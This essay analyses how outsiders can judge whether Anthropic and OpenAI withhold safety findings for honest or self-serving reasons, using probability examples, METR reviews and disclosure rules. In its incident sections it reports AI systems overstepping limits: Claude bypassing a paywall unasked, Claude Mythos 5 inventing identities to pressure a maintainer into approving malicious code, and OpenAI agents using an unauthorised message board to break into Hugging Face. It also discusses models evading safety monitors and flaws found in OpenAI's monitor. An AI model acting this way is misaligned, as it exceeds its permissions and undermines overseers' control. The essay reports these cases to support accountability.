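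If motive doesn't decide whether the secrecy was right, one might ask why outsiders should care about it. The best answer is that they will soon have to judge another claim they can't check. Suppose that when an honest company says a redacted passage would help criminals, this is true 90% of the time, and that for a self-serving company it is true 50% of the time. An outsider who thinks there is a 30% chance that the company is self-serving should believe the claim with a probability of

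0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 78%.

At a 71% chance that the company is self-serving, the figure drops to 61%.

A defender of the company could reasonably object that outsiders need to know how reliable it is, and that motive is a poor guide to that. Sincere people can be repeatedly wrong about hazards, and a selfish company may be careful if it would have to pay for the damage. If outsiders have a record of how often the company's past claims were true, they should rely mainly on that. But the record is less useful for judging the next claim when the company has more to lose than before. It then helps to know whether the company was accurate because it cared or because it had no reason to mislead anyone.

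### Suspicion that nothing could change

Critics who always read a company's silence as guilt and its disclosures as marketing can't learn anything from what the company does. Each reading is sometimes right, since companies do hide bad news and alarming disclosures can be good advertising.

Suppose a critic thinks there is a 60% chance that a company is self-serving and a 50% chance that it will publish a certain bad result. If silence would raise the first estimate to 75%, publication must lower it to 45%, because the two outcomes are equally likely and must average to the critic's current 60%. A critic whose suspicion would rise either way should already be more suspicious, or has made a mistake.

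The critic may fairly answer that a self-serving company would sometimes publish bad news too, for example if a journalist already had it. In that case, publication is weak evidence of honesty, and the critic should lower the estimated probability that the company is self-serving only a little. But the critic shouldn't raise it, because a disclosure can be compatible with selfishness without being evidence of it.

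Critics are as prone to motivated reasoning as anyone. In *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, Kahan writes that research shows even expert scientists sometimes judge evidence by whether they like the conclusion, but he warns against seeing this only in people one disagrees with. A critic who spends five hours looking for a selfish motive behind a disclosure and five minutes checking a damaging leak makes the same mistake as the company's reviewer.

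Critics can guard against this by saying in advance what would change their minds. If a company publishes a plainly unfavourable finding that is safe to release and that nobody else was about to reveal, that should count in its favour, particularly if the finding shows carelessness and doesn't make the model look powerful. So should following a written rule when doing so hurts the company, or withholding a flattering report because it is dangerous. Outsiders would rarely hear about a withheld report unless a reviewer confirmed it.

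A random check of the company's redactions could be stronger evidence than any of these. Suppose independent experts draw ten redacted passages at random and find that nine are hazardous. If 90% of an honest company's redactions and 50% of a self-serving company's are hazardous, the chance of finding exactly nine is 39% for the honest company and 1% for the self-serving one. A critic who thought the company was 71% likely to be self-serving should lower that to about 6%. The company might still have published equally dangerous reports that flattered it, so the critic could reasonably ask the experts to read a sample of its flattering reports too.

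## The tests applied to Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

Anthropic's 2026 record suits these tests unusually well because METR read much of what the company withheld from the public and could describe some of it in general terms. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they did the work of about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

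METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast wouldn't have been surprising. METR could publish that conclusion, but Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said its redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

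### What readers can still check

The public evidence comes mainly from an index that combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other methods of analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR gets 1.4 when it includes every developer's models.

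Readers can therefore check roughly how large the acceleration is, but they can't check its cause. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that the public version omits METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.)

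The cause matters because a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy depends on it. As Cotra summarizes it, Anthropic crosses the threshold if its models improve at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is plausibly the reason. Outsiders now have enough evidence to argue about the first condition but very little about the second.

METR included a table of the evidence it saw but couldn't describe publicly. As Bot Mutiny summarizes it, the missing evidence falls into four kinds. Each might help another developer, and each would also help the public judge the risk:

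| Redacted evidence | How it might help a competitor | Why the public might want it |
|---|---|---|
| Key intermediate measures | Shows what to track when building a better model | Would let others check the estimate of the acceleration |
| Estimates of algorithmic progress | Show how much can be gained without more computing power | Would help to separate AI's contribution from other causes |
| Details of bottlenecks | Show where to spend money and effort | Would indicate whether the acceleration is likely to continue |
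| Forecasts | Show what a competitor will have to match | Would show what Anthropic itself expects |

Some of this evidence may be reassuring, even though METR's main conclusion was alarming. Anthropic may, for example, have redacted details of a bottleneck that will soon slow its progress. METR wrote that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to interpret it.

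### The bad news that Anthropic published

Anthropic's risk report of 14 August 2026 is the best evidence that the company doesn't simply suppress alarming findings. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the 186-page document, notes that Anthropic raised its severity rating for two of the four kinds of risk, though neither rose above "low". One was the risk from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend), which Anthropic had called "very low" in February.

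The report also revealed that Anthropic's filters against bioweapons had been off for contractors' chats. The Next Web reports that the company first deployed models with these filters in May 2025, and that the gap lasted until April 2026. Anthropic therefore didn't know the filters were off for those chats when it assessed the risk of such weapons in its February report.

About four months passed between the end of the gap and the report. Anthropic had published its previous risk report in February, so it may just have waited for the next one. That would be reasonable for a routine rating but slow for news that a safeguard against bioweapons had failed. To judge the delay, outsiders would need to know when Anthropic discovered the gap and whether it told any government before it told the public.

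Bot Mutiny summarizes two other incidents that Anthropic has acknowledged. In one, Claude was working on an internal statistics project when it bypassed a paywall without being asked and collected vote counts from the state of Georgia. Anthropic said Claude had accessed only totals, not individual voters' records. In the other, the UK AI Security Institute was testing Claude Mythos 5 when the model invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer to approve malicious code. The institute said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm.

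These two disclosures are weaker evidence of candour than the risk report. The first incident reached the public through Axios. That counts in Anthropic's favour if the company brought Axios the story, but less so if Axios already had it, because Anthropic would then have had little to gain by denying it. The second happened in the institute's own test, so the institute already knew about it and Anthropic couldn't have kept it entirely to itself.

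Outside commentators were fairly impressed by the risk report. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that some of the new information was alarming and that Anthropic hadn't been obliged to reveal it. He thought better of the company overall, provided it was not "silently omitting the worst of it".

That proviso is hard to check, but METR's October 2026 review of the section on misalignment is relevant. METR agreed that the risk was low, but examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led it to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The withheld examples were more alarming than the published material. They may also have been more hazardous to publish, because an account of how a model evaded a monitor could help a person or another model do the same.

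Anthropic has left out reassuring information too. Earlier in 2026 it published a test of whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention, and described the model's high score as concerning. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) discloses that Anthropic later told the evaluators privately that the test had flaws and that the model was probably worse at this than reported, which would make the published score too alarming. METR (2026) also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no" when summarizing a staff survey about the model, which presumably made the model look less capable. Because the two mistakes had opposite effects, carelessness explains them as well as bias does.

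On the first test, Anthropic's record doesn't show whether it withholds alarming findings more readily than reassuring ones that are similarly hazardous to publish, because outsiders have only a handful of cases and no list of what Anthropic left out. METR could have supplied part of that list. Besides the redacted passages, it received a good deal of information that never appeared in any version of the report, but it didn't review whether Anthropic was right to leave each item out. Counting how many alarming and how many reassuring items were left out despite being harmless to publish would do more to settle the question than another dozen disclosures.

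### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The most awkward comparison for Anthropic is between the public and private versions of one claim in the August report. The public version stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read both versions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

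The public wording was more reassuring than the private version, even though it dropped one qualification that made the estimate less alarming as well as one that made it more alarming. As an invented example, suppose the authors thought there was a 60% chance that the true figure was below two and a 40% chance that it was above. "Not yet by a factor of 2" would then be more likely right than wrong, but readers who took it at face value would think there was almost no chance that the figure exceeded two.

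Brinsa reports that METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of the company's main measures pointed to a speed-up of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been a more informative description than "less than two". This seems right, particularly because the company's own threshold is two, and "less than two", though true, doesn't show how close the figure was to it.

There are innocent explanations. The authors may have had to give a single answer to the question of whether the company had reached two, and "not yet" was their best guess. They may have removed the central estimate because a reader could use it to work out something confidential. And although METR's November figure looks like a contradiction of the August report, it partly measures something else. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) explains that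 the August claim compared the company's research with how fast it would go without AI. METR compared current progress with past progress, whatever the cause. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the rate to

1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8

times what it was, which is still below two. The August report also covered only the period up to 15 July, so some of the difference could be three months of further acceleration.

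The size of the acceleration also depends on the baseline. METR noted that an unusually slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could make the recent acceleration look larger. The threshold, however, refers to the fastest rate the company sustained in the past. Suppose Anthropic's models improved by an average of 10 points a year before October 2025, with a best long stretch of 12 points a year, and by 20 points a year afterward. Recent progress is then 2 times the average but only about 1.7 times the best sustained rate. Cotra and Anthropic could both be sincere, even though Cotra reads METR's report as showing that the company has already crossed the threshold and the company told prospective investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" it.

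Two disclosures count against the idea that Anthropic was trying to hide the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave an estimate of at least 1.5 about six weeks before METR's report. Anthropic also let METR reveal the difference between the two wordings, although it could apparently have redacted the private one. A record of the editing would be the most useful further evidence. It could show whether someone cut "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor" to avoid awkward questions, which would be self-serving, or removed it along with a confidential number, which probably would not be.

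### Does competition explain the redactions?

Anthropic has always been open about the commercial side of these redactions. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, wrote on X that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster. Self-interest therefore doesn't need to be proved, but the company may also have had an interest it didn't mention, such as avoiding alarm before it sold shares to the public. The timing makes this worth examining. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company invited METR in while preparing for its stock market debut, which it then planned for later in November.

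The first of the four questions about consistency is whether Anthropic publishes other material that its reason would cover. The answer depends on how broadly one reads the reason. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were each producing eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In an informal staff poll included in METR's report, people said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Figures like these, and METR's headline, could accelerate competitors just by persuading them to use AI more heavily in their research. The figures also make Claude look useful, so a company choosing facts that help sales would be expected to publish them.

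But none of these figures shows how to do anything. If Anthropic means that it withholds know-how and publishes results, the distinction is sensible, and most of METR's table fits it. A competitor could use details of a bottleneck to decide which part of its own research to fix first. Forecasts fit less well, since a prediction that the next model will score 20% higher doesn't reveal how to build it. Anthropic may have a different legitimate reason for withholding forecasts, because companies about to sell shares have to be careful about public predictions. If that was the reason, it would have been better for Anthropic to say so.

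Another decision is harder to explain by competition. Midway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Because the check was dropped rather than redacted, a count of redacted passages would miss it. A bare percentage would teach a competitor very little about training a model, but a low one would embarrass a company that presents itself as the cautious developer. It is also possible that the two kinds of work overlap too much for a fair figure to exist, or that the staff who could produce one were busy. A rough range, such as "between 5% and 15%", would have met any reasonable concern about competitors, so it would be useful to know whether METR offered to accept one.

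Anthropic's explanation hasn't changed much. The only reason METR's report quotes is the danger of accelerating other developers. Later statements add commercial sensitivity, but Anthropic had already given commercial reasons for redactions in 2025. This consistency counts modestly in its favour. So does its agreement in advance to let METR disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the redactions mattered, because a company that wanted to hide the extent of its secrecy wouldn't have agreed to that.

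### The request from Parliament

The clearest test of Anthropic's reason may come from the British House of Commons. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs its Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked the company for the full, unredacted report. Anthropic refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), Pip White, who runs Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, wrote that the redacted information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers, so the company could not give the committee the report or the missing information. White accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify and called it "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

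Byrne replied the same day in a letter with the same title, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026). He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material but pointed out that the company could still share it in confidence, and he asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

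Byrne is right that Anthropic's stated reason explains why it wouldn't publish the report but not why it wouldn't let the committee read it. Competitors learn nothing from a document that only a few MPs have seen. Anthropic had already shown the material to METR, so it can't regard every outside reader as an unacceptable risk.

Anthropic has less protection against disclosure by MPs than by METR, though. METR signed a nondisclosure agreement for an earlier review, and it would lose its access if it broke one. Parliamentary privilege protects MPs from being sued over what they say in Parliament, so Anthropic would have no legal remedy if an MP read a passage aloud there. Anthropic has some reason to worry about this, because in 2018 another Commons committee obtained internal Facebook documents that a Californian court had sealed, and published about 250 pages of them.

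For this reason, a second refusal would be only weak evidence of a hidden motive. Suppose that 60% of companies that were worried only about competitors would refuse to hand over a confidential copy, compared with 80% of those that also wanted to avoid embarrassment. An outsider who started with a 30% suspicion of a hidden motive would raise it to 36% after a refusal:

(0.3 / 0.7) × (0.8 / 0.6) ≈ 0.57.

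A supervised reading would be a better test. Anthropic could let the committee's specialist adviser read the report in its London office without taking notes. Or it could show the report to the UK AI Security Institute, with which it already works, and let the institute tell the committee whether the redactions hid anything important. Suppose that, among companies that had refused to hand over a copy, 10% of those worried only about competitors would also refuse a supervised reading, compared with 50% of the others. A refusal would then have a likelihood ratio of 5 and raise the suspicion from 36% to 74%. If Anthropic suggested such a reading itself, the suspicion should fall well below 30%, since a company with something embarrassing to hide would be unlikely to volunteer to show it to a government institute.

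Mowshowitz suggests more bluntly that the US Congress should subpoena the full report. A subpoena would give legislators the evidence, but it would reveal less about motive, because honest and self-serving companies would both have to comply.

### What METR found behind earlier redactions

Outsiders can't yet apply the third test to the November redactions, because none of the material has come out. METR's earlier reviews are the nearest substitute. In each of these cases it read what Anthropic had redacted and judged whether the company's reasons were true:

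| METR's review | What Anthropic redacted | Effect on METR's conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, on sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Fairly small technical passages | Only some details of differences between models mattered |
| March 2026, on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Five passages | Small |
| November 2026, on the acceleration of research | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | Large |

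In the first review, METR agreed that the redacted passages were either commercially sensitive or open to misuse. It thought that publishing them would have added little to transparency or safety, or even done harm. But it recommended that Anthropic summarize some of the redacted information on how its models differed, and the company added some detail to the public version. An honest company would be expected to do this when a reviewer finds a way to withhold less.

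The second review found small inaccuracies in the labels. Anthropic had marked four of the five passages as intellectual property, but METR said one of the four contained no intellectual property and was only commercially sensitive. Anthropic had marked the fifth as a matter of public safety, and METR would have preferred "public safety and operational security". METR thought that publishing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding of the risk, though the company could have released part of one with fairly little downside.

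None of the five passages, as METR describes them, was there just to hide an embarrassment. If 90% of an honest company's redactions would pass such a check and 50% of a self-serving company's would, five passes out of five have a ratio of

(0.9 / 0.5)⁵ ≈ 19

in favour of honesty. That overstates the case. Anthropic knew that METR would read the passages and comment on them in public, so even a self-serving company would have been careful. METR also judged them partly by whether they were commercially sensitive, and a passage can be both commercially sensitive and embarrassing.

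Another problem with relying on this record is that the earlier redactions were few and hardly affected METR's conclusions, so Anthropic gave up little by being scrupulous about them. The November redactions were far more extensive and came just before a share sale. A critic could fairly suspect that the company became more secretive when it had more at stake.

An ordinary explanation fits the facts about as well. The first two reviews were about whether a model might sabotage its developer's work, and Anthropic could make most of that argument without revealing how it builds models. The third was about how fast Anthropic's research is going, which is close to the heart of its business. Anthropic was already treating the subject as confidential early in the year. When METR reviewed the February report's section on automated research, Anthropic gave it a private supplement that, according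 to METR, included results from the company's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. The public evidence in that section was so thin that METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had had nothing else to go on. (It agreed that the risk was very low because of its own tests and because nobody had since reported that the model had automated research in any key field.)

That makes the share sale a less likely explanation for the November redactions, though Anthropic may also have kept the February evidence private because it expected to sell shares eventually. The most informative comparison would be a later METR assessment of the same subject, done when no sale was near. If Anthropic then let METR publish the same kinds of measures, even though competitors could still use them, its concern about competition would look like a pretext for at least some of the November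 redactions.

METR's judgments are also open to question. METR noted that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one member of the November team had discussed a role with Anthropic and declined a job offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work. These facts are reasons to discount METR's praise slightly, but not its complaint that Anthropic had redacted most of the best evidence, because making that complaint put its future access at risk.

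### OpenAI's six incidents

OpenAI disclosed six incidents on 16 September 2026, the earliest of them from October 2025. The company's new deadlines are six and twelve business days, whereas the October incident was not made public for more than 200 business days.

Some of that time may have passed before OpenAI knew about the incidents. If OpenAI discovered the October incident the next day, it withheld the finding for most of a year. If it discovered the incident in July while searching old records, it took about two months to disclose it. So when OpenAI learned of each incident matters more than when the incident happened.

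OpenAI's disclosure of six incidents on the same day resembles a pattern that finance researchers found, in which managers hold back bad news and then release it all at once. One bad headline usually does less damage than six. But a company that has just decided to disclose such incidents will also have a backlog, which it will naturally release all at once. If OpenAI was clearing a backlog, it should disclose later incidents one at a time, within the new deadlines, whereas if it prefers to release bad news in batches, it should do so again.

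The first test should compare real incidents with reassuring results of the same kind, such as findings that a suspected incident was a false alarm. Safety tests of new models are a poor comparison because OpenAI usually publishes the results, good and bad together, when it releases the model, so the launch date determines the delay. If OpenAI turned out to have announced several false alarms within days but held real incidents for months, the need to investigate would explain little of the difference, because false alarms need investigating too.

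The new deadlines matter more for the second test than the old incidents do, because OpenAI set them before the cases they will cover. Their value depends on when the count starts. Suppose a model gets into another company's computers on 1 March, an employee notices on 3 March, and a committee confirms on 30 April that this was an incident. A twelve-day deadline would fall on 15 March if counted from when the employee noticed, and on 12 May if counted from the committee's confirmation. Under the second rule, OpenAI could meet every deadline and still keep an incident quiet for as long as the committee took. It also matters who decides which events count as incidents, because a company could avoid a deadline by classifying an embarrassing event as something else.

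### The attack on Hugging Face

Outside researchers investigated one incident at OpenAI before the September disclosure. Several of the company's AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) coordinated through a message board they had no permission to use. Over several days, they broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 26 August, METR published a short investigation by two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization.

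Both facts are alarming, and the second is unfavourable to OpenAI. The investigators examined how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together, which would have been hard without OpenAI's records. If the company supplied those records voluntarily, it deserves credit. It had less choice about whether the break-in became known, because the victim was another company that could have disclosed it. The case is therefore weak evidence of how OpenAI treats incidents that only its own staff know about.

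If OpenAI disclosed incidents with outside victims within weeks but took months to disclose purely internal ones, that would suggest that it discloses quickly when somebody else might do so first. The delay could also mean that the internal incidents were less serious. Coders could separate these explanations by grading each incident's seriousness before they learn who else was affected.

OpenAI also let outsiders look for weaknesses in the system that monitors its internal agents. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks looking and found vulnerabilities in the system as it existed on and before 21 July. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected the system in use, but METR hadn't verified this.

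This finding is hazardous and embarrassing. A detailed account of an unpatched weakness could help an agent, or an employee who controls one, evade the monitor. Publishing only the date of the system and the fact that it had weaknesses avoids most of that danger and still reveals the embarrassing part. Anthropic could have made a similarly limited disclosure about the incident it blacked out of its August report.

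If OpenAI has fixed the weaknesses, fear of misuse becomes a much weaker reason for withholding the details. Independent testers could check the fixes by trying the same attacks on the current system. If the attacks fail and OpenAI still won't publish how they worked, it will need to explain who could use them. It might answer that other companies run similar monitors with the same flaws, which would be a good reason to wait until those companies had fixed theirs. That answer would also be easy to check, because OpenAI could tell METR in confidence which companies it had warned.

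Coders would have to apply the third test to each of OpenAI's six incidents separately, asking whether an account without the technical details could have helped anyone do harm when OpenAI first learned of the incident. If it couldn't, the danger of misuse would not explain the delay, though an unfinished investigation or a request from the police might. OpenAI said nothing publicly about its 2023 breach until a newspaper revealed it more than a year later. Disclosing the six incidents is an improvement on that, even if one of them was almost a year old.

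## Rules that make withholding easier to check

Outsiders can compare withholding rates only if they have a list of what a company found. They can check a stated reason only if it is specific enough to compare with other cases, and they can judge whether withheld material was hazardous only if it is eventually released. Four existing rules provide some of this information, but two apply only to the US government.

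| Rule | Permitted reasons for withholding | Who can read the full text | How long withholding can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California's law on advanced AI | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, US national security, compliance with other laws | The developer, which must keep it for five years | No limit |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Protecting safeguards, security and sensitive commercial information | The EU's AI Office | No limit |
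| Executive Order 13526, on US classified information | Damage to national security that an official can identify or describe | Officials with clearance, and an appeals panel | Until a set date or event, normally within 25 years |
| Foreseeable-harm standard, in US freedom of information law | Harm that an agency reasonably foresees to an interest the law protects, or a legal ban on disclosure | A judge, if the person who asked for the record sues | Until a request succeeds |

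### California's closed list

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, allows a developer to redact the safety documents it must publish only where this is "necessary" on one of the five grounds in the table. Unlike Anthropic's own list, this one is closed. The developer must also describe what kind of material it cut and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. This mainly helps with the second test, because outsiders can check whether the company treats similar material the same way elsewhere.

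The weak point is trade secrets. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) explains that almost any information can qualify if the company keeps it secret and the secrecy is commercially valuable. That can include knowledge of what doesn't work, so a company could argue that a failed safeguard is a trade secret. Hattingh was writing about the bill shortly before the governor signed it, and the final law also has no procedure for contesting a redaction. Martinez points out that a developer could also cite legal compliance to redact other companies' secrets.

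A company can also leave a fact out instead of redacting it. SB 53 asks large developers for summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and an omission from a summary leaves no redaction to explain. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. But BillTrack50 lists the maximum civil penalty as $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the law counts as large.

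California officials see a little more than the public. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, every three months by default. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger. The office must begin publishing anonymized annual reports on these incidents by January 2027, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. These reports could give outsiders a count for the whole industry but not for one company. The count will also be low because, for example, the theft of a model qualifies only if it results in death or injury.

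SB 53 does not give the state routine access to the redacted passages. An earlier bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have let the Attorney General read developers' unredacted safety protocols, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

### The EU code and its confidential reader

Developers that sign the EU's July 2025 code, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, promise to give the EU's AI Office their risk reports on new models with only the redactions that national security laws require. They also promise to keep their records for at least ten years. They publish only summaries of the reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks.

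The AI Office can compare what a company tells the public with what it tells the regulator, as METR did for Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2". The public can't make this comparison, and EU law requires officials to protect trade secrets. The Office could still publish a yearly count of the summaries it found more reassuring than the full reports without revealing any secrets. A company could game this by wording its confidential report as cautiously as its public one.

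Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but it still has legal duties under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's power to enforce those duties with fines was due to begin in August 2026.

### Two rules for government secrets

Section 1.7 of Executive Order 13526 forbids officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. An AI company could adopt most of this list, but it could hardly adopt the last item, since competition is its most common reason for secrecy.

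A ban on certain motives is hard to enforce, because an embarrassed official can usually find some real danger to cite. Other parts of the order are easier to check. Officials must mark which portions of a document are classified and give a reason, and they shouldn't classify anything if there is significant doubt about the need. Under Section 1.8, staff should challenge classifications they think are improper, and agencies must protect them from retaliation. A company could easily copy these rules. Portion markings would help outsiders apply the second and third tests by showing how much of a document the stated danger covers.

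The foreseeable-harm standard, which Congress added to the Freedom of Information Act in 2016, addresses vague reasons for withholding. Besides showing that a record falls into a category the law lets it withhold, an agency must reasonably foresee that releasing the record would do harm, and must consider releasing part of it. In 2021 a federal appeals court told the FBI that it had to explain concretely how releasing the particular records would discourage frank discussion, and that general warnings about this weren't enough.

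The standard doesn't apply to private companies, but it applies to NIST's unpublished report on attacks against AI systems. If someone requested the report, NIST would have to say what harm it foresaw from each part it withheld. An AI company that adopted the same standard would have to write "this passage would let a user switch off the filter on our current model" instead of just "public safety". Such reasons take longer to write, and some would reveal too much. Lawyers would also soon learn which phrases reviewers accept.

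### What evaluators may say about the cuts

METR set out an approach in October 2026 and applied it at Anthropic. The company could redact any non-public information, but METR kept the right to say whether it had done so and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted information. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

This right is a small burden on a company and makes all three tests easier, because outsiders at least learn that something important is missing. METR had been less strict in its pilot with four companies earlier in the year. It mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, so some vivid supporting evidence was left out without a note. Companies could also leave the pilot silently at any point before they approved the use of their non-public information. Readers saw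 results for Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but couldn't know whether a fifth company had left after seeing an unwelcome draft.

It would also help if evaluators had the right to say whether the withheld evidence would, on balance, make readers more or less worried. METR did something similar when it disclosed that withheld examples had lowered its opinion of Anthropic's monitoring. Sometimes even this would reveal a secret, and a company might object. But if evaluators did it for dozens of redactions, outsiders could start to compare how often the company withholds alarming and reassuring evidence.

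OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 have other useful terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* promises a public account of the access that Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, requests and OpenAI refuses. Transluce will also give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This reporting may restrain OpenAI's managers, but the committee belongs to the same organization. Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so it may have to leave out its most important findings even if publishing them would be harmless.

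Apollo Research, another evaluator, has a term similar to Section 1.7. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's statement that OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". The word "simply" leaves room for dispute, since an unfavourable finding will usually contain something confidential.

### Registering tests in advance

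The same agreement shows why it helps to announce an assessment before it begins. On 16 November, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) listed four things the team would examine, including whether training gives models an incentive to subvert their developers' control and whether they do so when OpenAI uses them internally. By early December, the two sides were arguing about the scope. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apollo's head of research said OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training", which OpenAI called a mischaracterisation.

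Outsiders can't yet tell who is right, but they can compare the final reports with the four original questions. If Apollo had announced nothing until it finished, a narrow study would have looked like what it had planned all along.

Registering a company's own tests would do the most for the first test, because it would supply the missing list. A short entry could name the model, the method, the main measure and the date by which the company expects a result. Writing the entry takes little time compared with running the test, and a company that doesn't want competitors to read its plans can publish only a hash of the entry. The entry must include the main measure because a company can otherwise switch to one that makes the results look better, as the antidepressant trials showed.

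A company could game the register by trying every test privately and registering only those the model passed. Suppose the model would pass half of the tests, and that when the company repeats a test the model passed, it passes again 90% of the time. The register would then show a pass rate of 90% instead of 50%. Requiring the company to register tests before the model has finished training would prevent this, as would letting an outsider pick the tests at random from a registered pool.

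It is unclear whether anyone knows enough to choose the right tests in advance. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' safety claims. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, replies in effect that this is premature, because companies' current claims are too vague to disprove and no company's claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. Cotra would rather have evaluators form their own hypotheses and look for evidence in many ways.

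A register can accommodate both views if it has a separate section for unplanned discoveries. When an employee unexpectedly finds a model evading its monitor, the company would log the date and a one-line description, even if it withheld the details. Otherwise the register could list every planned test while many unplanned discoveries went undisclosed.

### Judging hazard without knowing whom it helps

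Before a company decides whether to withhold a report, it could ask someone to judge the hazard without knowing whether publication would help or hurt the company. This would prevent some of the bias that the first test is designed to detect. For a planned safety test, the simplest way to do this is to set the publication rules before the results exist. The reviewer reads the method and decides, for example, that the company will publish the success rate of any attack but withhold the attack's exact wording until it has fixed the flaw.

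Unplanned findings need their identifying details hidden, much as they do when outsiders code them. A colleague could do this, for example, by writing that an attack worked on "a widely used model" instead of naming the model. But the colleague could also make an unwelcome report sound more dangerous than it is.

A company could also test its reviewers directly. Suppose it takes 40 attacks, randomly labels half as having broken its own model and half as having broken a competitor's, and warns the reviewers beforehand that some labels are false. If they want to withhold 12 of the 20 "own" attacks and 6 of the 20 "competitor" attacks, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in that direction about 6% of the time. This isn't conclusive, but it is better evidence than most outsiders will have, because random labeling makes it unlikely that one group of attacks was much more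 hazardous. The company might not want to publish the result, so it should register the test before running it.

### Redaction logs and confidential readers

A redaction log lists each cut with its length, the reason, the person who asked for it and any milder version the company considered. When someone sues a US agency for records, the agency gives the court a similar list of what it withheld, with a justification for each item, and the judge may ask to see the documents. A log mainly helps with the second test, because it makes it easy to check whether a reason given for 30 different passages was applied consistently.

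A company can cheat by labelling every redaction "commercially sensitive". Less obviously, it can leave an awkward passage out of the first draft, so that there is no redaction to log. Reviewers can guard against such omissions by comparing the report with the register of tests, or with the documents that staff used to write it.

Someone also has to check that the entries are true. Hattingh proposes that developers submit their redactions to a state's attorney general, who could challenge a claim of trade secrecy after hearing from the company and considering other ways to inform the public. Under a second proposal, a company couldn't redact a trade secret that the public needed in order to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks. It could still redact the passage for another reason, such as public safety.

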